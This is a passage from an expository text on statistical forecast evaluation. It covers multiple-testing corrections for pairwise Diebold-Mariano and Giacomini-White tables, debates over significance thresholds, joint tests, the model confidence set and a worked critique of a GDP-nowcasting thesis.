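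Software will give wrong answers if it receives the whole square table. If the mirrored cells contain 1s, passing all 12 values to a Benjamini-Hochberg function doubles the number of tests and halves the limits, which reduces the rejections in the example from five to three. The function should receive one p-value per pair. For one-sided Diebold-Mariano tests, this requires first doubling the smaller of the pair's two p-values.

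### Using the dependence: bootstrap step-down methods

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections allow for the worst possible dependence between tests, so they are stricter than necessary when the tests largely repeat one another. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, give the extreme case in which all the p-values are identical. An uncorrected 5% threshold would then be enough, because there is effectively only one test.

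Their method estimates the dependence from the data. They describe it for strategies compared with a benchmark, but it extends to tests of average loss for all pairs:

1. Compute the t-statistic of the mean loss differential for each pair.
2. Build an artificial sample by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random, with replacement. Keep all the models' losses for a period together.
3. Compute the t-statistics again in the artificial sample, but measure each mean from its value in the original data. Record the largest absolute value.
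4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The critical value is the number that 5% of the recorded maxima exceed. Reject every null whose original statistic is larger in absolute value.
5. Find a new critical value using only the remaining pairs, and continue until there are no further rejections.

Subtracting the original means makes the null true in the artificial samples. Keeping the losses together preserves the correlation between models, and drawing blocks preserves the correlation between neighbouring periods. The critical value usually falls as pairs drop out because fewer comparisons remain, which is also why Holm's limits rise.

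The gain depends on the models. For the ten equally accurate models described earlier, the ideal first critical value is 3.16, hardly lower than Bonferroni's 3.26. The gain is larger when a researcher compares nine similar models with a single benchmark in one-sided tests and the nine differentials have correlations of 0.9. The critical value then falls from about 2.5 to about 2.1, which raises the p-value limit from 0.006 to about 0.02.

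For the Giacomini-White test, the researcher can resample the products of the differential and the test function, subtract their original means and use the largest $T$. The researcher should form the products before resampling, because if the lags were formed from resampled losses, the lag for the first period of each block would come from a different part of the sample.

The method controls the family-wise error rate only in large samples. Forty quarters of data divided into blocks of eight give only five separate blocks, too few to estimate the tail of a distribution. Clarke, Romano and Wolf provide a Stata command, `rwolf`, in *The Romano-Wolf Multiple Hypothesis Correction in Stata*.

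Logical links between hypotheses can also raise the limits. If four models do not all have the same expected loss, at most three of the six pairs can have equal expected loss, so after one rejection Holm's second limit can be 0.05/3 instead of 0.05/5. These links hold for tests of average loss, or for any test function that is the same for every pair, but not when each test uses its own lagged differential, because the three tests for models A, B and C then involve different variables.

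### What belongs to the family

Every correction depends on which tests the researcher counts together. A researcher who proposes one new model may need to correct only for its comparisons with nine existing ones. At the 5% level, the Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0056, compared with 0.0011 for all 45 pairs. But the researcher has to name the model before seeing the results. If they pick the best of ten columns from the table and correct for nine tests, they ignore the search through the other columns.

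Some claims need no correction. Suppose a researcher names a model in advance and will say that it beats all nine others only if all nine tests favour it at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one of the nine nulls is true, and the researcher would have to reject that null to make the claim, which happens at most 5% of the time. The claim that a model beats at least one of the nine does need a correction, because any false rejection would support it.

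An electricity trader in Germany can treat the German table as its own family of tests. But a researcher who searches five tables for a market where a new model works should count all 225 tests, which lowers the Bonferroni limit to 0.0002. If the researcher instead controls the family-wise error rate at 5% within each market, the chance of at least one error across the five tables can reach 25%.

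The false discovery rate is less sensitive to how tests are divided into families. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling it separately in several families also controls it overall, if the families are large enough and do not consist only of true nulls. Their example is a disputed study of lead exposure in children, which had 35 outcomes in three groups. A family-wise correction within each group left six significant results, and a family-wise correction across all 35 outcomes left two. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate, gave nine in both cases.

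Testing each hour separately multiplies the number of comparisons by another 24. The Nordic p-value for the hour after midnight is 0.00000006. Multiplying it by 48, for 24 hours in two directions, gives about 0.000003, which is still far below the usual thresholds. The LEAR ensemble's advantage in that hour is therefore not a result of testing many hours.

Testing more horizons, loss functions or test functions can enlarge the family of tests that a correction has to cover. Giacomini and White ran 480 tests at the 10% level, so 48 would reject on average if every null hypothesis were true. A company that has already chosen absolute loss and a one-day horizon can ignore the tests for other combinations of loss and horizon. If it tries several test functions and keeps the one with the smallest p-value, the tests for all the functions it tried belong to the same family.

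The choice of models to compare can also change which hypotheses the Benjamini-Hochberg method rejects. Suppose four models give six pairwise p-values, of which the smallest is 0.02 and the others are large. The limit for the smallest is 0.0083, so the method rejects nothing. If we add a fifth model that forecasts much worse than the other four, we get four new p-values near zero. The p-value of 0.02 is now the fifth smallest of ten, its limit rises to 0.025, and the method rejects, although the evidence about that pair has not changed. Holm's limit would still be 0.0083, since six hypotheses remain after the four easy rejections. This effect can occur in tables that include a naive forecast as a formality.

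Xu and colleagues warn that trimming a Benjamini-Hochberg list after seeing the data can break its guarantee on the false discovery rate. Suppose a table has 40 rejections and two are false, an error share of 5%. If researchers then discuss only the four rejections that involve their own model, both false ones could be among them, which would raise the share to 50%.

### Variants that nobody reports

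Researchers often try more models than they report in a table. If a researcher tests 20 versions of a model that are all as good as the benchmark, using independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. The chance is lower when the versions are similar, because their results are correlated, but a reader who sees only one p-value cannot correct for the unreported tests.

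Inoue and Rossi make this point about estimation windows, and it applies equally to predictors, data transformations and neural network settings. Lago and colleagues found that researchers studying electricity prices often choose such settings by trying them on the test data. The test results then partly reflect how well the researcher searched. Choosing the settings on a separate, earlier validation period avoids this.

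Choosing a winner from the finished table has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose ten equally good models are tested over 730 days, and their daily losses have mean 1, variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5. The winner's average loss will be about 0.96, and the t-statistic for the winner against the worst model will average about 2.2, which would look significant if this were the only comparison.

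A researcher can find out how good the best variant is by choosing it on the first part of the evaluation period and testing it on the rest. If the sample is too short to divide, the researcher should include every variant in the family of tests and report how many there were, so that readers can at least apply a Bonferroni correction. For example, a p-value of 0.004 from the best of 20 variants becomes 0.08.

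### The case against correcting exploratory work

Some statisticians recommend leaving p-values unadjusted. Benjamini and Hochberg cite Saville (1990) as an example and attribute the view partly to the loss of power from family-wise corrections. An exploratory table is meant to suggest which models to study further. A later test can expose a false lead, but a good model missed at this stage may never be reconsidered. It also seems strange that adding model C to the table should weaken the evidence on models A and B.

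The last objection is correct for a reader who had only the comparison of A and B in mind. The p-value for that pair is unchanged, and such a reader can use it without correction. But most people look for the green cells in a heat map, and they need the correction to account for how many green cells chance alone would produce.

The argument about later tests holds only if someone runs them. Benjamini and Hochberg suggest the false discovery rate for screening because too many false leads would burden the next stage. An exploratory study could limit that rate to 10% or 20% and print the unadjusted p-values alongside. A study that ends by recommending a model for use is no longer exploratory and needs either new data or a stricter correction.

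### Where 0.05 and 0.10 come from

Neither level has a mathematical basis. Ronald Fisher, in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), called 0.05 a convenient limit because it corresponds to a deviation of about two standard errors. His tables also had columns for 0.10 and 0.01, and economists still commonly mark results at 10%, 5% and 1%. Before computers, looking up whether a statistic passed one of these levels was much easier than calculating an exact p-value.

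A heat map that turns black at a p-value of 0.10 makes the weakest customary significance level the most visible boundary in the table. With two degrees of freedom, p-values of 0.09 and 0.11 correspond to $T$ values of 4.8 and 4.4. A few unusual days could move a pair from one to the other, but only the first would be coloured. If all 45 null hypotheses were true, a Giacomini-White table would still have 4.5 coloured pairs on average.

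Readers also can't correct for the number of tests by eye, because the colour scale runs from 0 to 0.10 and the Bonferroni limit for 45 pairs is 0.0011. Every p-value below that limit falls within about the first 1% of the scale. Outlining the cells that remain significant after a stated correction, or colouring the map by adjusted p-values, would solve this.

### Proposals to change the threshold

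In *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association does not forbid thresholds, but it advises against basing scientific conclusions or business decisions only on whether a p-value passes one. It also asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and all the p-values they computed. For a pairwise table, this includes the pairs and variants that did not give the hoped-for result.

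Three years later, an editorial in the association's journal *The American Statistician* urged researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". Many readers took this for official policy, so the association's president set up a task force that included Yoav Benjamini. In a 2021 statement, the task force defended p-values and significance tests as useful tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

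In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed a default level of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and suggested calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They argue that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. By one common bound, it multiplies the odds against the null by at most 2.5, while a p-value of 0.005 multiplies them by at most 14. If those odds started at 1 to 10, the null would still be more likely true than false after a p-value of 0.05.

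Keeping a test's power at 80% with the 0.005 threshold requires about 70% more data, so a two-year test period would have to grow to nearly three and a half years. The authors also say that the lower threshold does not replace corrections for multiple testing. With 45 independent tests of true nulls, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.005 is still 20%. Of the six p-values in the worked example, only 0.001 would count as a discovery.

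Others would drop thresholds altogether. *Scientists Rise Up Against Statistical Significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019), which gathered more than 800 signatures, calls for researchers to stop sorting results into significant and non-significant. They would still report p-values as numbers, and would discuss the whole range of effects compatible with the data. For forecast comparisons, this would mean reporting each mean loss differential with its confidence interval.

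Fixing a significance threshold in advance stops people who have to make a decision from changing the threshold to suit the result. This is a good argument for a fixed threshold when a regulator is approving a risk model or a journal is judging a claim. It is weaker for a forecaster who has to use one of two models tomorrow. If switching costs nothing, the model with the lower predicted loss is the better choice even when the p-value is 0.30. Otherwise the decision depends on the cost of switching, which neither a 0.05 nor a 0.005 threshold takes into account.

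## Tests that compare all the models at once

Even a corrected table of 45 p-values shows only indirectly whether ten models differ at all, or which of them could be the best. Several tests address questions like these directly, using the losses of all the models together.

### One Wald test for every model

Borup and Thyrsgaard extend the Giacomini-White test to any number of forecasting methods. Their null hypothesis is that all the methods have the same expected loss in every period, given the information set. Four methods form six pairs, but three loss differentials are enough (first minus second, second minus third, third minus fourth), because the others are sums of these. The researcher multiplies each differential by each variable in the test function and stacks the products in one vector. The Wald statistic $T$ has the same form as for two methods. With $k+1$ methods and $q$ variables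 there are $qk$ moment conditions, and $T$ has a chi-squared distribution with $qk$ degrees of freedom if the null is true. Listing the methods in a different order does not change $T$. The test gives a single p-value, so the researcher does not have to correct for running multiple pairwise tests.

The example in the section on reading a table has four invented electricity models (the network, the member, the ensemble and the wind model) and covers 365 calm and 365 windy days. Using a constant and a windy-day indicator gives six moment conditions. $T$ is 26.8 and the p-value is 0.0002, so the four models are not all equally accurate on both kinds of day.

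The p-value gives no hint of which model is responsible. Borup and Thyrsgaard therefore add an elimination rule, which extends Giacomini and White's two-step decision rule:

1. Regress the differentials on the test function, and use the latest values of the variables to rank the methods by predicted loss.
2. Test whether all the remaining methods are equally accurate.
3. If the test rejects, remove the method with the highest predicted loss and return to step 2. Otherwise, keep all the remaining methods.

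At the 5% level, the result in the example depends on the weather forecast. Before a windy day, the rule removes the network, the member and the ensemble in turn and keeps only the wind model. Before a calm day, it removes the wind model and keeps the other three, because the test on those three gives a p-value of 0.058.

Borup and Thyrsgaard applied the rule to daily forecasts of S&P 500 variance. Four closely related models had similar average losses, and a joint test did not reject equality (p = 0.39). But when the test function included an indicator for whether the market fell the previous day, three of the four were in the best set mainly after falls, and the fourth mainly after other days.

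The number of moment conditions grows quickly with the number of methods. Ten methods, with a constant and all nine lagged differentials as the test function, give 90 conditions and a covariance matrix with 4,095 distinct entries. With 100 forecasts, such a test cannot reject at the 5% level, because $T$ cannot exceed 100 and the critical value is 113. Too many conditions can also cause false rejections. *Statistical tests for multiple forecast comparison* (Mariano and Preve, 2012) develops a joint test of average losses and finds that it rejects a true null too often in moderate samples, a problem that the paper's correction only partly solves.

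To correct this, Borup and Thyrsgaard shrink small covariances to zero before inverting the matrix. In their simulations with up to ten methods and 250 or more forecasts, this kept the rejection rate close to the nominal 10%. A further adjustment adds to $T$ when an individual mean product is large, which helps when only one or two methods differ from the rest. With shrinkage, however, the order of the methods can affect the result in a finite sample.

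As explained earlier, the full null cannot be true for three or more different forecasts of a single outcome under squared loss, so a rejection is evidence only about the chosen moment conditions. Testing those conditions alone requires a long-run variance, which Borup and Thyrsgaard's one-step conditional formula does not include.

The theory also rules out expanding windows. It allows the fixed scheme, but McCracken's counterexample applies to the joint test too, because the two-model test of average loss is a special case of it.

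### Many models against one benchmark

A bank that already uses one model may only want to know whether any alternative is better. White's Reality Check (2000) and Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) are for this purpose. Write $d_{j,t}$ for the benchmark's loss minus the loss of alternative $j$, so that a positive value favours the alternative. The null hypothesis is

$$E[d_{j,t}]\le 0\quad\text{for every alternative } j .$$

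The researcher computes the mean differential for each alternative and takes the largest. She then uses the block bootstrap from the previous section, recentring the means so that the null is true, to estimate how large this maximum could be by chance. The p-value is the share of resampled maxima that exceed the observed one.

White recentres every mean at zero, as if each alternative were exactly as good as the benchmark. Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2020), in *Conditional Superior Predictive Ability*, explain that this makes the test very conservative when some alternatives are clearly worse. White's original statistic also does not divide the means by their standard errors, so one erratic model can dominate the maximum. If a single alternative has a differential with a standard deviation of 1 over 730 days, it needs an average lead of 0.06 for a rejection at the 5% level. Adding a poor model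 whose differential has a standard deviation of 5 raises the required lead to 0.30, although the evidence about the first alternative is the same.

Hansen's test divides each mean by its standard error, which lowers the required lead to about 0.07 if the two differentials are uncorrelated. It also leaves out alternatives that are clearly worse than the benchmark when computing the critical value. With 730 forecasts, that means those with a t-statistic below about −1.94. Once the poor model is left out, the required lead is 0.06 again.

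The researcher has to choose the benchmark before seeing the losses. If the benchmark is the model with the lowest average loss in the table, no alternative has a positive mean differential and the test cannot reject. A rejection means at least one alternative is better than the benchmark, but not necessarily every one with a lower average loss. Romano and Wolf's stepwise method, described in the previous section, identifies the alternatives that are significantly better.

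arch's *Module Reference*, the documentation of a Python package, lists both the superior predictive ability test and the stepwise method. The package also lets users call the first under the name `RealityCheck`, so a paper that reports a "Reality Check" from this software may have used Hansen's refinement.

### The model confidence set

Without a natural benchmark, a researcher can look for all the models that could be the best. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, define the best models as those with the lowest expected loss, and construct a set that contains all of them with a chosen probability, such as 95%, in large samples. The procedure is a loop:

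1. Start with all the models.
2. Test the null hypothesis that all the models still in the set have the same expected loss.
3. If the test rejects, remove the worst model by a fixed rule and return to step 2. If it does not, stop.

One version of the test uses the largest absolute t-statistic among all pairs of models in the set and gets its p-value from a bootstrap. The rule then removes the model with the higher loss in the pair that produced this statistic. The next table applies this version to the average losses of the four electricity models, with p-values computed from the joint normal distribution that the bootstrap would approximate.

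| Models in the set | Largest t-statistic | p-value | Next to be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, member, ensemble, wind model | 2.70 (member − ensemble) | 0.03 | Member |
| Network, ensemble, wind model | 2.03 (network − wind model) | 0.11 | Network |
| Ensemble, wind model | 0.41 (ensemble − wind model) | 0.69 | Ensemble |
| Wind model | – | 1 | – |

At the 5% level, the loop removes the member and stops at the second test, leaving the network, the ensemble and the wind model in the set. The network stays even though its average loss of 1.06 is higher than the member's 1.02. The ensemble's small lead over the member is precisely estimated, so the member is unlikely to be the best model. The network's losses are less closely correlated with those of the other models, so its true rank is less certain.

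Each model also gets its own p-value, which is the largest p-value from the tests up to and including the one that removed it. In the example these are 0.03, 0.11, 0.69 and 1. If the first three tests had p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02, the third model removed would get 0.04, because a loop run at the 3% level would have stopped at the second test and kept that model. A model belongs to the 95% set if its p-value is at least 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the model is the best.

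Repeated testing usually increases the chance of a false rejection, but here the loop stops at the first test that does not reject. In a large sample, the tests remove all the inferior models before any of the best ones, so the first true null hypothesis is the one for the best models alone. The test rejects that hypothesis at most 5% of the time, so the chance of a false rejection anywhere in the loop is also at most 5%.

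The removal rule has to match the test. A joint Wald test on the four average losses gives a $T$ of 11.6 with three degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.009. The difference between the member and the ensemble accounts for 7.3 of that 11.6, but a rule that removed the model with the highest average loss would discard the network. Hansen and colleagues point out that a large Wald statistic need not mean that any particular model is inferior, and they require further tests before removing one. Borup and Thyrsgaard's elimination rule has no such safeguard, so the sets it produces do not have the same justification in small samples.

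The original article had a mismatch of this kind. *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”* (Hansen, Nason and Lunde, 2014) explains that a programming error paired the wrong statistic with the removal rule in one set of simulations and in the inflation application. It recommends the version used in the table above, which produces smaller sets than the alternative based on each model's loss relative to the average.

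When the data contain little information, the set stays large. Hansen and colleagues compared how well 25 equations fitted the US federal funds rate, using quarterly data from 1979 to 2006. The procedure excluded equations without the previous interest rate, but it did not identify which measure of economic activity belonged in the equation. A large set is a sign of low power and does not show that its members are equally good. Adding weak models can also raise the critical value in the early rounds and leave more models in the set.

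The method requires the distribution of the loss differentials to stay the same over time, a stricter condition than Giacomini and White's. Nested models also cause problems when the parameter estimates converge to their true values, and Hansen and colleagues suggest a rolling window to avoid some of them. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht have since developed tests for pairs and larger groups of models that may overlap. Models overlap when only the predictors they share, or none of their predictors, have predictive power.

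### Whether a benchmark loses in any state

The model confidence set and the superior predictive ability test compare average losses, so they can miss a model that is better only in certain conditions. Li and colleagues combine the benchmark comparison with Giacomini and White's conditional approach. Their null hypothesis is that the benchmark's expected loss is no higher than any alternative's, whatever the value $x$ of a known state variable $X_t$:

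$$E[d_{j,t}\mid X_t=x]\le 0\quad\text{for every } j \text{ and every } x .$$

The researcher regresses each differential on a constant and several functions of the state variable, such as its powers. The fitted curve estimates the alternative's lead in each state. The researcher then adds a margin of error around the curves, wide enough to account for checking every alternative in every state. The test rejects if any alternative's estimated lead exceeds its margin in at least one state, and a plot of the curves shows which states those are.

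A Giacomini-White test with only a constant and the state variable could miss such a lead. Suppose an alternative is better when economic uncertainty is very high or very low, and worse in between. The differential and its product with uncertainty could both average zero, even though the fitted curve would be U-shaped. The flexible regression can detect this because it uses more functions as the sample grows.

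Li and colleagues compared forecasts of stock volatility. HARQ, a model that uses past volatility over several horizons and allows for measurement error, generally had the lowest average loss, but a simple autoregression with one lag was significantly better in some states. They also compared eight forecasts of monthly inflation. The four from machine learning had nearly indistinguishable average losses, but one of them, bagging, did extremely badly when macroeconomic uncertainty was unusually high or low.

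A researcher can run the test with each model in turn as the benchmark. The models that the test does not reject form a confidence set for a model that is at least as good as the others in every state. The electricity example has two states, so each benchmark has six comparisons. The wind model's largest deficit is 0.11, against the ensemble on calm days. Its t-statistic is 2.10, below the 5% critical value of about 2.25 for six comparisons, so the test does not reject the wind model. The test rejects each of the other models because the wind model beats them on windy days, with t-statistics of at least 2.67 and critical values of at most about 2.4.

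The confidence set therefore contains only the wind model, even though it had the highest average loss on calm days. This would be weak support for using it every day. The null hypothesis is that the benchmark does at least as well as every competitor in every state, but with a noisy sample the test may miss a state where it does worse. Estimates are especially uncertain at the extremes of a continuous variable, where there are few observations. Li and colleagues found that the usual Newey-West variance estimates distort the test's size, so they use a version that first removes much of the autocorrelation.

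### A case with 26 quarters

Attolico's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Opening the Black Box*, compares nine models for estimating Singapore's current-quarter GDP growth over 26 quarters, from the start of 2017 to mid-2023. It uses a confidence set and then Giacomini-White tests. The 90% confidence set keeps six models: three penalised regressions, two regressions on condensed predictors and one neural network. The set is large, as expected with so few quarters. It includes LASSO, a penalised regression whose mean squared error of 4.97 is about three times the elastic net's 1.67, although the elastic net is also a penalised regression in the set.

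Attolico then combines the six models in three ways and compares all nine forecasts with a random walk, an autoregression and a dynamic factor model. None of the 27 p-values exceeds 0.00012. The thesis describes the tests as conditional, but the test function is a constant, so the tests compare average losses.

Both steps use the same 26 quarters. Models that were lucky in that period are more likely to survive the selection, and the same luck then helps them against the benchmarks. The p-values are therefore too small as evidence about the selected models. The effect is probably modest, because the procedure removed only three of the nine models. If all nine models and a benchmark were equally accurate, with equally correlated losses, always keeping the best six would raise their average t-statistic against the benchmark by about 0.35.

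The four quarters of 2020 matter much more. The elastic net's mean squared error is 25.6 lower than the random walk's over the whole period, and those four quarters account for about 75% of the gap. The average difference is about 127 in 2020 and 7 in the other quarters. Even if the differences did not vary within each of these two groups, the ordinary standard error of the overall average would be about 8.5, so a Wald statistic based on it could not exceed about 9. Attolico reports 28.6. The robust variance estimate used there must be less than a third of the ordinary variance, which is hard to believe for a series dominated by one crisis. A statistic of 9 gives a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.07 after a Bonferroni correction for 27 tests.

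In the 22 quarters outside 2020, the elastic net's root mean squared error was still 61% lower than the random walk's. A separate test on those quarters would be more convincing than the p-values for the full period.

Two other features weaken the tests. The models use an expanding window, which Giacomini and White's theory excludes. According to the thesis's formulas, two of the three combinations also weight the models using errors up to and including the quarter being estimated. The weights are already unequal in the first quarter, when there are no earlier errors from the evaluation period. So six of the 27 tests evaluate estimates that use the outcome being estimated.

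Attolico could have avoided using the same data twice by choosing the models on forecasts for earlier years, since the data begin in 1990, and keeping 2017 to 2023 for the tests. Another option was to include the three benchmarks in the initial collection. If the procedure had then removed the random walk, the removal alone would have been evidence that the random walk was not among the best models, and it would already have accounted for the search across all twelve.

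### Which test for which question

The right choice depends on whether there is a benchmark and whether the user can act on a known variable.

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do two models named in advance differ, given known variables? | Two-model Giacomini-White test | One p-value |
| Do any of several models differ, given known variables? | Borup and Thyrsgaard's joint test | One p-value, then sets of models from the elimination rule |
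| Does any alternative beat the benchmark on average? | Superior predictive ability test | One p-value |
| Which alternatives beat the benchmark on average? | Romano and Wolf's stepwise method | A list of alternatives |
| Which models could have the lowest average loss? | Model confidence set | A set of models, with a p-value for each |
| Does any alternative beat the benchmark in some state? | Conditional superior predictive ability test | A decision, and the states where the benchmark loses |
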